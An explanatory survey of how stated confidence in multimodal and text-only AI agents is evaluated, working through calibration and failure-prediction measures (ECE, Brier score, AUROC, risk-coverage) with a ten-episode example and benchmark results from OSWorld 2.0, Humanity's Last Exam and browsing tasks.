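# Calibration and failure prediction as tests of confidence in multimodal agents

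## Agents, outcomes and stated confidence

A multimodal agent is a computer program that carries out a task by repeatedly receiving an image of its surroundings and choosing an action, until it stops or runs out of steps. The surroundings can be a desktop computer, a video game or a kitchen seen through a robot's camera. A large language model that accepts images as well as text usually chooses the actions. Users can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, and it will normally give a number.

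Researchers test an agent's stated confidence in two ways. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches the success rate, so about 80% of the attempts to which an agent gives an 80% chance should succeed. Failure prediction measures how well confidence separates failed attempts from successful ones, with failures expected to have lower confidence. Both tests are older than agents, and they suit a single question with a single answer better than a task of several hundred steps. Much of the best evidence on such long tasks also comes from agents that only read and write text, so it is indirect evidence about agents that work from images.

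### An expense claim in 493 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a task in which an agent has to claim back a user's costs for attending a machine-learning conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The agent sees screenshots and acts by clicking, scrolling and typing. At the start, the reimbursement policy is open in a word processor, and an inbox, a bank account and the expense system are open in browser tabs.

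In the run traced in the benchmark's paper, the agent scrolls to the account codes that the policy prescribes at step 9. At step 102 it opens a receipt for a four-night stay, where it needs only the total of $2,353.99, listed after a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes. At step 139 it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number, which appears nowhere else. It checks the charges against the bank record at step 249, writes a short script to assemble the attachments at step 274, and submits the claim at step 492.

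*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, describes the loop formally. At step *t* the computer is in some state, which includes every file, window and server record. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* that shows only part of that state, and issues an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The action puts the computer in a new state, and the agent receives a new partial observation. The loop ends when the agent issues DONE, issues FAIL for a task it judges impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments and is 500 in *OSWorld 2.0*. One attempt, from first observation to end, is an episode, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "rollout".

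A script then scores the final state. It gave the expense claim 0.76 out of 1 because the agent got a per-diem location slightly wrong and left a few images out of the attachments. Tests of confidence usually need a binary outcome label, 1 for success or 0 for failure. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents an agent system and tests it on the same benchmark, counts a task as a success only if its final score is exactly 1, so the expense claim gets the label 0.

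An agent's stated probability of success is its estimate of the chance that it will complete the task, not of how much of the work it will get done. A forecast of "about 75%" is therefore not nearly right just because the agent did most of the work before failing. The two quantities can differ widely: in the results of June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available partial credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks. An agent with those results that accurately predicted its partial credit and reported it as its chance of success would be overconfident by about 34 percentage points.

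### What an open-ended task adds

The expense claim differs from a question about a photograph in four ways. With the photograph, the model gets all the evidence at once, there are only one or a few right answers, answering does not change the photograph, and the answer can be judged immediately.

The agent never sees the whole situation. The employee number is in a report it has not opened, and a new email that changes the claim can arrive while it is working. A confidence score it gives at step 10 is partly a guess about screens it has not seen.

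There are also many correct ways to do the job. The agent may read the bank record before or after the receipts, and may build the attachments by hand or by script. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for assuming a single solution and so penalising correct alternatives; their own scripts check the results instead. Having several valid routes makes it unclear what a "correct step" is, and so makes confidence in each step hard to assess. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a study of text-only agents in simulated households, games and shops, Hathidara (2026) concludes that correctness at a single step is ill-defined and uses the final outcome as the only label.

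An agent's actions also affect what it sees next. If it misreads a receipt and types the wrong amount, that amount appears on the next screenshot, looking like any other entry in the form. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence among four difficulties for embodied agents, which perceive and act through a real or simulated body. The other three are the mixture of images and text, the choice between asking about a small action and asking about a large goal, and the lack of access to the internals of commercial models. Later actions can also help the agent recover. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that text-only research agents often drop one line of search for another midway, so low confidence in the abandoned line does not necessarily mean the agent will fail.

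Finally, a long episode yields only one outcome label. If an agent states its confidence at each of 493 steps, all 493 numbers share that label, which gives far less information than 493 separate tests would. Hathidara warns that error bars computed over steps are too narrow for this reason. Collecting more labels is expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a cost of roughly $72 per task for its best system, so running all 108 tasks costs close to $8,000 and yields 108 labels.

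### How researchers obtain the number

Stated confidence is a probability of success that the agent gives in words or digits. Researchers mostly call it "verbalised confidence". They use it mainly because companies that sell language models often return only text and withhold the probabilities that the model assigns to each token (a word or word fragment). Li and colleagues wanted to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, so they could use only models with public weights.

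Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give a further reason, which is that token probabilities measure how natural the next word is, not whether the sentence is true. "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" reads naturally but is false. A stated confidence level refers to the whole claim, but it is also text from the same model and can follow habits of speech. In their experiments, most of the stated levels fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five.

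Asking for the answer and the confidence in one prompt takes the fewest model calls. With a second call, the researcher can give the question and answer back to the model in a fresh session and ask how likely the answer is to be right, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Xiong and colleagues call this self-probing, and Yu and colleagues call their version for agents self-intervention.

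With agents, a third procedure is to ask for confidence at every step. Hathidara's prompt requires an action on one line and a whole number from 0 to 100 on the next, and Li and colleagues use the same scale. Small models do not always follow this format. Hathidara records 0.5 whenever the number is missing or malformed. In the shopping environment, the untrained text-only model in that study produced a well-formed number in only 8% of samples, so most of its recorded confidence values there would be this default.

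Asking for confidence at every step can also mean asking about either the end of the episode or the step itself. Hathidara asks each time about the end of the episode. In one of their prompts, Xiong and colleagues ask how sure the model is of each reasoning step and multiply the answers, while Yu and colleagues average their step scores. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60 when multiplied and 0.95 when averaged.

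### Confidence in what

An agent filing the expense claim could be confident that the total on the receipt reads $2,353.99, that its next click will land on the submit button, or that the finished claim will pass every check. The first is confidence in a perception, the second in an action, and the third in the whole task, and each needs its own label.

Yu and colleagues ask the agent about its perception after it has taken in the scene and before it plans, then about its action just before it acts. They can check its perception against the game's internal data. Single actions are easy to check where the target is known. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) deals with GUI grounding, which means finding the screen position to click from a screenshot and an instruction. A click is correct if it falls inside the target's box. One of the datasets holds 1,581 such clicks, each judged separately,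 which gives far more outcomes to test against than 108 long episodes.

Someone about to delegate a job wants to know the agent's whole-task confidence, which Hathidara defines as the probability that this episode will succeed, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. It should change as the episode unfolds, and researchers record it at chosen points, called checkpoints. (*OSWorld 2.0* uses "checkpoint" differently, for an item on its scoring list.) *VLAConf* (2026) similarly estimates the chance of task success for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, but it uses the model's internal representations instead of asking the model to state a number.

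An agent's confidence in its individual actions is poor evidence that it has completed the whole task. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that current agents carry out individual actions well and fail because they lose track of a constraint, miss a message or skip a final check. Such an agent could be right to be 99% sure of every click but badly overconfident if it were also 99% sure that it had completed the task.

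### Where the two tests come from

In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trace calibration to Glenn Brier's 1950 score for probability forecasts and Philip Dawid's 1982 account of the well-calibrated forecaster. Calibration needs a companion test because a forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In 1973, Allan Murphy split Brier's score into parts, including one for reliability, which is another name for calibration, and one for how well the forecasts separate different cases. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg drew a similar distinction in 1983.

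Calibration and failure prediction both became prominent in neural network research in 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues measured the calibration of modern image classifiers and Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used a classifier's confidence to identify its mistakes. When Xiong and colleagues later studied language models, they described these as the two usual tasks, citing work from 2015 onwards that included a study of medical images. They ran both on five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found that better prompts cut the calibration error substantially, while failure prediction stayed difficult. Those models are now several generations old, but the result is a good reason not to substitute one test for the other.

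In March 2025 Yu and colleagues applied calibration and failure prediction to embodied agents in thirty Minecraft tasks, using nearly the same definitions and the same measures as earlier work on quiz questions. They describe their work as the first on eliciting confidence in open-ended multimodal environments. A quiz answer is right or wrong, but in Minecraft they had to choose one standard for perception and another, task success, for planning, and then combine scores from many steps into one. Much of the later disagreement between evaluations comes from choices like these.

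### Ten episodes and three uses

An invented example illustrates the difference between the tests. An agent attempts ten tasks and states one confidence level for each task as a whole.

| Stated confidence | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

The mean confidence is (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 7.4 / 10 = 0.74. The base rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, is 5 / 10 = 0.50. The agent is therefore overconfident by 24 percentage points on average, and its confidence exceeds its success rate in every row. However, rows with higher confidence also have higher success rates. Whether the agent judges itself well depends on what its stated confidence is used for.

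On one view, an agent's stated confidence is the probability that it will succeed. Someone deciding whether an attempt is worth making needs 0.9 to mean that the agent succeeds nine times in ten, and this agent's stated confidence would mislead them in every row of the table.

Stated confidence can also be treated as a ranking of risk. A supervisor with time to inspect only two of the ten episodes can choose the two with the lowest confidence, both of which are failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in real language-model agents. Their confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, so it could not be used as a probability without recalibration, but it was still useful for ranking.

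The remaining view treats confidence as a trigger for intervention. Hathidara, for example, describes an agent that can continue, verify with a further observation, or hand over to a human. Lin and colleagues argue that the question then becomes whether acting differently now would change the result, rather than how likely the episode is to fail. Good scores under the other two views do not establish this. *CalVLA* (2026), which trains robot policies so that their confidence separates failures from successes, states that this separation is distinct from calibration and does not show that a recovery attempt would help. In the ten-episode example, stopping the agent whenever it reports a confidence of 0.5 loses no successes. Whether it adds any depends on whether a person or a second attempt would have completed those two tasks, which the table does not record.

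## The case for judging confidence by calibration

Suppose a botched expense claim costs $100 to fix. Asking a person to check the claim before submission costs $15 and, for simplicity, always prevents the failure. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, submitting without asking costs (1 − *p*) × $100 on average, which is less than $15 when *p* is above 0.85. With other costs, the agent should submit without asking when *p* exceeds 1 − *A*/*L*, where *A* is the cost of asking and *L* is the loss from a failure.

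The agent in the ten-episode example would get this decision wrong. It states 0.9 four times, above the 0.85 threshold, and fails once, which costs $100. Asking in all four cases would have cost $60. The agent's success rate in those cases was only 0.75, so a user who knew that rate would have asked.

A user with enough past episodes could find a good threshold by trial and error, even if 0.9 didn't mean a 90% chance of success, but that threshold would suit only one pair of costs. If asking costs $60, the threshold falls to 0.4. The agent never states less than 0.5, so it goes ahead with all ten tasks and loses $500 on five failures. Using the true success rates of 0.75, 0.5 and 0, it would ask about the two tasks with a rate of 0 and lose $300 on the other eight, for a total of $420. Calibrated probabilities would work for either pair of costs without more testing.

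Calibration also matters when confidence levels are added together. The ten stated levels sum to 7.4 expected successes, but anyone who planned staff time around that total would have two or three more failures to handle than expected. A user choosing between two agents can compare their stated confidence directly only if 0.8 corresponds to the same success rate for both.

Some agents already act on thresholds like this. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a search agent for images and text that makes up to six rounds of tool calls and stops early if it declares that it should stop and gives a confidence above 0.7. The number of wrong answers this rule lets through depends on how often the agent is right when its confidence is above 0.7. Accuracy can be far lower than the stated confidence. In *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of text-only web agents, the best model was right on 53% of the questions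 where it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%.

### Measuring the gap

Let *Y* be the outcome label of an attempt and *c* the agent's stated confidence. The agent is calibrated if

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every level *p* that it states. This is a property of groups of attempts, so one failure at 0.9 is no evidence of miscalibration.

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis against success rate on the vertical. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. The ten episodes give three points, (0.9, 0.75), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), all below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that real agents are overconfident because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it.

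Agents can state many different levels, so researchers usually group attempts into bins of similar confidence. If bin *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* attempts, with mean confidence *c<sub>k</sub>* and success rate *r<sub>k</sub>*, then the expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap:

ECE = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) |*r<sub>k</sub>* − *c<sub>k</sub>*|

For the ten episodes, that is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.24. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

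RMS error = √( Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) (*r<sub>k</sub>* − *c<sub>k</sub>*)² )

This gives √0.075, or about 0.27. It is higher than the ECE because squaring gives more weight to the large gap at 0.5.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus the base rate, and for the ten episodes the gap is 0.24. Unlike ECE, it shows the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so an agent that is overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones can have a signed gap of zero. The gap's absolute value is never larger than the ECE, which is never larger than the RMS error on the same bins. These bounds help in reading published tables, which often give only one of the three measures.

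The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of (*c* − *Y*)² over all attempts, so a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum and a success at 0.9 adds 0.01. The ten episodes add up to 2.50, for a score of 0.250. Murphy's split, where *r* is the base rate, divides the score into three terms:

Brier = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) (*c<sub>k</sub>* − *r<sub>k</sub>*)² − Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) (*r<sub>k</sub>* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

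The reliability term is the squared calibration error, 0.075. The resolution term measures how far the groups' success rates are from the base rate, and it lowers the score by 0.075. The base-rate term, 0.250, depends only on how often the agent succeeds. The split is exact here because every attempt in a group has the same stated confidence, but it is approximate with wide bins.

### The constant forecaster

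The usual objection to calibration is that a useless forecast can pass the test, such as a weather forecaster's "30%" every morning. If the agent stated 0.5 for all ten tasks, its ECE would be zero.

Reporting a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, alongside ECE answers this objection. If an attempt's true chance of success is *q* and the agent states confidence *c*, its expected Brier score is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest only when *c* = *q*. An agent that can tell which attempts are more likely to succeed therefore improves its expected score by stating its confidence accordingly, an incentive ECE does not provide.

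| Forecast for the ten episodes | ECE | RMS error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Recalibrated: 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 |

The stated forecast and the constant have the same Brier score because the agent loses as much through overconfidence as it gains by separating the groups. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence level with the success rate observed at that level, which removes the loss and keeps the gain. It does not reorder the attempts, so it cannot help an agent whose confidence carries no information.

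This makes overconfidence less serious than it looks, provided that accuracy rises with confidence. It did for the text-only agents in *BrowseConf*, whose accuracy was close to zero when they stated less than 70% confidence and more than double the overall average when they stated more than 95%. Their stated confidence would be useful if it were recalibrated.

The 0.175 in the table is too good, though, because the corrections were fitted and scored on the same ten episodes. Two failures are too few to predict that every future task at 0.5 will fail. A fair test fits the corrections on some episodes and scores them on others. Even then, the corrections may not carry over to a new set of tasks. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-only browsing benchmark based on Korean sources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers 30.0% of its questions correctly, compared with a reported 83.4%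 on the original BrowseComp. If the model's stated confidence were the same on both, corrections fitted to the original would leave it overconfident by more than 50 percentage points on the Korean questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) raises a different objection, that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly and states 0% has an error of 100%. The Brier score has the same problem, since it gives these models 0 and 1, its best and worst values. Both measures assess how well stated confidence matches the outcome, not how often the model is correct. The objection is right, but a reliable warning of failure is still useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a task, even if it is no substitute for a better agent.

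Researchers should therefore report the success rate too, especially when they train agents to be calibrated, because an agent could improve its calibration score by failing predictably. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which presents a calibration training method for text-based search agents, reports accuracy, ten-bin ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, a measure of failure prediction. In most settings, the method's preferred reward produced higher accuracy and better calibration than a reward based on a weighted Brier score, so a score that works well for grading forecasts is not necessarily the best reward for training.

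### Bins and small samples

Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 on half its attempts and succeeds on 70% of them, then states 0.8 on the other half and succeeds on all of them. Its confidence is off by 20 points in each half. But a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has a mean confidence of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.85, so the measured error is zero.

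Bins that wide are common in browsing benchmarks, and Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidence falls between 80% and 100%. When nearly all attempts fall in the top bin, ECE is little more than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states 0.5 for 15 episodes, each with a true success rate of 0.5. It cannot succeed exactly 7.5 times, so the gap between its stated confidence and its measured success rate is never zero. On average, the gap is 3,432 / 32,768, or about 0.10. If the stated confidence and true rate are both 0.9, the average gap is still about 0.06. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin, so these chance gaps don't cancel across bins. The average gap shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many.

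This is a serious problem for long tasks. Splitting one run of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* into seven equal bins would leave about 15 episodes in each. An ECE of 0.10 from such a run would be weak evidence that the agent was miscalibrated.

Using fewer bins reduces the error due to chance but hides more of the real calibration error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured this trade-off on simulated data, where the true calibration error is known, and found that the number of bins giving the least biased estimate grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of attempts, and use those bounds to work out the best number of bins. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method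 scores best, so a comparison between agents should at least use the same bins for all of them.

The squared error is easier to correct because chance adds a known amount to it on average. This amount is the true rate times one minus that rate, divided by the number of episodes in the bin. Researchers can estimate it as *r<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *r<sub>k</sub>*)/(*n<sub>k</sub>* − 1) and subtract the estimate from the squared gap. For the ten episodes, the correction cuts the squared error from 0.075 to 0.017, so chance could account for most of the apparent miscalibration. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies such a corrected estimator and derives a confidence interval from it.

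*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error without bins, using a recalibration function fitted on separate data. For the absolute gap, the function only has to correctly show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, which is easier to learn than the exact success rate. If an agent is overconfident at every level, the absolute error equals its signed gap.

### Exam questions

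The best-known use of calibration error in current benchmarks is in question answering, where the model takes no actions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult academic questions, about 14% of which need an image. The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the correct one and extracts the confidence, recording 100 if there is none, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence counts as a completely confident mistake. Phan and colleagues compute the RMS calibration error from these records.

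They also rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which kept accuracy low and left much room for overconfidence. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy. In early 2025, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89, close to the 97 or so it would have had if it had always stated 100%.

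By late 2026 the leading models were much more accurate. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top system had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Higher accuracy can account for some of the fall in calibration error since 2025, even without better self-assessment. If a model always states 90% confidence, its error falls from 85 to 40 when its accuracy rises from 5% to 50%.

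Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids this problem. The second- and third-placed systems answer 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. A model with the same accuracy that was always certain would have an error of about 54, so the third-placed system is hardly better calibrated than that. The second-placed system's mean confidence can be no more than about 67%. Further down the ranking, two systems with accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% have errors of 72 and 34. Calibration clearly varies for reasons other than accuracy, yet Scale Labs ranks the systems by accuracy and gives a margin of error only for accuracy.

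Since most of the questions are text, these figures are weak evidence about confidence on image questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) includes results on MMMU-Pro, a set of image questions. The paper's method had a calibration error two to five times lower than that of a common alternative, which samples ten answers and uses their agreement as the confidence. Stated confidence was competitive only for the strongest model.

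### Browsing for an answer

Browsing benchmarks are closer to agent work because the agent chooses its searches and decides when to stop, and a bad early choice affects what it finds later. But its confidence still concerns a short answer that a judge can compare with a known one, and its searches don't change the web. The agent with the expense claim, by contrast, has to predict whether it has left an email account, a set of files and a form in the right state. Answers to browsing questions are also meant to be easy to check once the agent has found the evidence, which should make calibration relatively easy.

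Much of this work follows BrowseComp, a text-only benchmark from 2025, but these papers do not all calculate "calibration error" the same way. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese version, and Lee and colleagues use ECE with five equal-width bins. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) also cites BrowseComp as its model but computes the error as *Humanity's Last Exam* does. All three are text-only, and their reported calibration errors are not directly comparable.

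*Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu et al., 2025) extends the format to video. Its agents search a fixed collection of about 12,000 videos, decide which to watch, and answer questions that depend on what the videos show. The results below come from the October 2026 revision and cover 450 questions. A basic agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The Video-Browser agent adds examples of successful past searches and a quick visual check of the videos each search returns.

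| System | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, basic agent | 39.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, Video-Browser | 45.1 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.4, basic agent | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, basic agent | 11.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Video-Browser | 27.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VideoAgent | 5.3 | 14.3 |

With Gemini, the upgraded agent is about 5 points more accurate than the basic one, but its calibration error is almost 18 points higher. One possible reason is that the visual check favours videos that look relevant, so the model sees convincing evidence even when it is about to answer wrongly. With Qwen, a much smaller model, the same changes raise accuracy and reduce calibration error. Someone who had set a confidence threshold for the basic Gemini agent would have to set it again after the upgrade.

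VideoAgent, an older system that Liang and colleagues adapted to the task, has the lowest calibration error in the table but answers only about 5.3% of questions correctly. Its mean confidence must be below 20%. An agent with the same accuracy that always stated 0% confidence would have an even lower calibration error of 5.3, so the constant-forecaster objection applies to a real multimodal result. A Brier score would help show whether VideoAgent's confidence contains any information, but the published results give only accuracy and calibration error.

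The text-only results from Lee and colleagues also show that more accurate models are not always better calibrated. On their 300 verified questions, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate model, at 45.7%, with a calibration error of 31.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini answer between 30% and 31% correctly, but their calibration errors are 17.7, 27.1 and 37.9. With 300 questions, chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

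Lee and colleagues also describe a common failure that may help explain the overconfidence. A model settles on a plausible candidate before it has checked every condition in the question, and from then on it searches only for support. In one case the model had to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. It settled on the wrong drama early and returned a song from that drama's soundtrack. By the end, most of what such an agent has read agrees with its wrong answer, so its high confidence fits the evidence it collected.

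## The case for judging confidence by failure prediction

An agent that settles on the wrong television drama and states 90% confidence in its answer is overconfident. This matters less if it states 99% when it has found the right one, because its user can then learn from experience to distrust 90%. If it states 90% either way, the user can't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence, because any correction to the 90% applies equally to both.

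The main argument for making failure prediction the first test of confidence is that recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot distinguish failures from successes that have the same score.

Some users also need only a ranking. A supervisor who inspects only the episodes with the lowest confidence doesn't need to know whether that confidence is 0.5 or 0.85.

### Comparing pairs

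The usual measure of failure prediction is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of successes above a confidence threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. With *n*<sub>1</sub> successes and *n*<sub>0</sub> failures,

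AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>0</sub>)

The ten episodes contain five successes and five failures, which make 25 success-failure pairs. Each of the three successes at 0.9 ties with one failure and ranks above the other four, for 4.5 points. Each of the two successes at 0.7 ranks below the failure at 0.9, ties with two failures and ranks above the other two, for 3 points. The total is 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 3 = 19.5, so the AUROC is 19.5/25 = 0.78.

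Recalibrating 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0 keeps the episodes in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.78. A constant forecast ties every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random numbers on average. A score below 0.5 means failures tend to get the higher confidence. Even forecasts that equal each episode's true chance of success may score below 1, because luck can also affect the outcomes. If the true chances at the three confidence levels were 0.75, 0.5 and 0, such forecasts would have an expected AUROC of about 0.78.

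In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a study of image classifiers, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that tied confidence scores lose information. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so values very close to 1 become exactly 1. For one classifier, such rounding errors occurred at a rate of 82% at standard precision, and its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when the calculation kept more digits. Language models that state confidence in multiples of five round much more coarsely.

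Small samples are as much of a problem for AUROC as for ECE. The best system on *OSWorld 2.0* completed about 22 of its 108 tasks. By the standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 22 successes and 86 failures has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.1 between two such agents could easily be due to chance.

### Looking for successes or for failures

AUROC treats successes and failures symmetrically. Someone who mainly wants to catch failures may prefer a measure based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected episodes that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of episodes in the target class that are selected. PR-P is the area under the precision-recall curve when successes are the target class, and PR-N is the area when failures are.

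To compute PR-P, we select the most confident episodes first. The four at 0.9 include three of the five successes, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Adding the four at 0.7 brings in the other two successes and lowers precision to 0.625. Weighting each precision by the recall gained at that step gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.70.

PR-N starts with the lowest-confidence episodes. Both episodes at 0.5 are failures, so precision is 1 at a recall of 0.4. Adding the 0.7 group gives four failures in six episodes, and adding the rest gives five in ten. The area is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.77.

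Random confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the agent's skill, but the chance levels of PR-P and PR-N depend on its success rate. If confidence is meaningless, attempts selected by confidence succeed about as often as attempts overall, so the chance level of PR-P is the success rate and that of PR-N is the failure rate. An agent that completes 20.6% of its tasks would get a PR-N of about 0.79 from random numbers. For an agent that completes 90%, the chance level is 0.1, and a PR-N of 0.5 would be a good result. PR-P and PR-N values are therefore not directly comparable between agents of different skill, and a table that omits the success rate is hard to interpret.

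### Acting on part of the work

Selective execution means acting only when confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise stopping or asking a person. The idea is much older than agents, and Jaeger and colleagues cite C. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Coverage is the share of tasks on which the system acts, and risk is the failure rate among those tasks. The table compares three thresholds on the ten episodes and includes a row for never acting. It calculates the cost of each rule as before, using $100 for a failure and either $15 or $60 for asking a person.

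| The agent acts | Coverage | Success rate | Risk | Cost, asking at $15 | Cost, asking at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | – | $150 | $600 |
| At 0.9 | 40% | 75% | 25% | $190 | $460 |
| At 0.7 or above | 80% | 62.5% | 37.5% | $330 | $420 |
| Always | 100% | 50% | 50% | $500 | $500 |

If a question costs $15, the cheapest rule is to ask every time; if it costs $60, the cheapest rule is to act when confidence is 0.7 or above and ask otherwise. The second rule costs $420, the same amount a user who knew the true success rates would have paid. This answers much of the argument that decisions need calibrated probabilities. A user with a record of past episodes can find the best threshold for any pair of costs from a table like this one, without assuming that a confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success. The record has to be large enough and similar enough to future work,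 but recalibration needs such a record too.

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines and extend the curve flat to zero coverage, which gives an AURC of 0.31 for the ten episodes. They add a point only where the confidence changes. An earlier implementation added one for every attempt, so the result depended on the arbitrary order of attempts with equal confidence. This would be a serious flaw for agents that use only a few confidence levels.

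Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on how often the agent succeeds. For an agent that fails half its tasks, a constant forecast gives an AURC of 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives about 0.15. For an agent that completes 20.6% of its tasks, even a perfect ranking gives about 0.47.

### When calibration made classifiers worse at spotting errors

The two aims conflicted in research on image classifiers. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible class and chooses the class with the highest probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this highest probability as a confidence score. In their tests on images, language and speech, it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so it could serve as a simple error detector.

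By then, researchers were also developing ways to reduce classifiers' overconfidence, and many assumed that better calibration would help detect errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and compared standard training with five methods known to improve calibration. They ran each experiment three times.

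For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup, which trains on blends of two images, cut the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but the AUROC fell from 90.8% to 86.9% and the AURC rose from 0.0099 to 0.0151. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets slightly below certainty, also improved calibration but lowered the AUROC to 81.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already handles well, cut the ECE to 1.60% and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%. Standard training had the highest average AUROC on CIFAR-10 in all four network designs. Not every measure got worse, since mixup improved the false-alarm rate at one fixed threshold. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

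Zhu and colleagues think mixup and label smoothing make failure prediction worse because they reduce confidence in correct answers too. This lowers the ECE by bringing average confidence closer to average accuracy, but it also makes correct answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones by their confidence. But they improved both calibration and failure prediction by looking for network weights that can change slightly with little effect on performance. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also make failure prediction worse.

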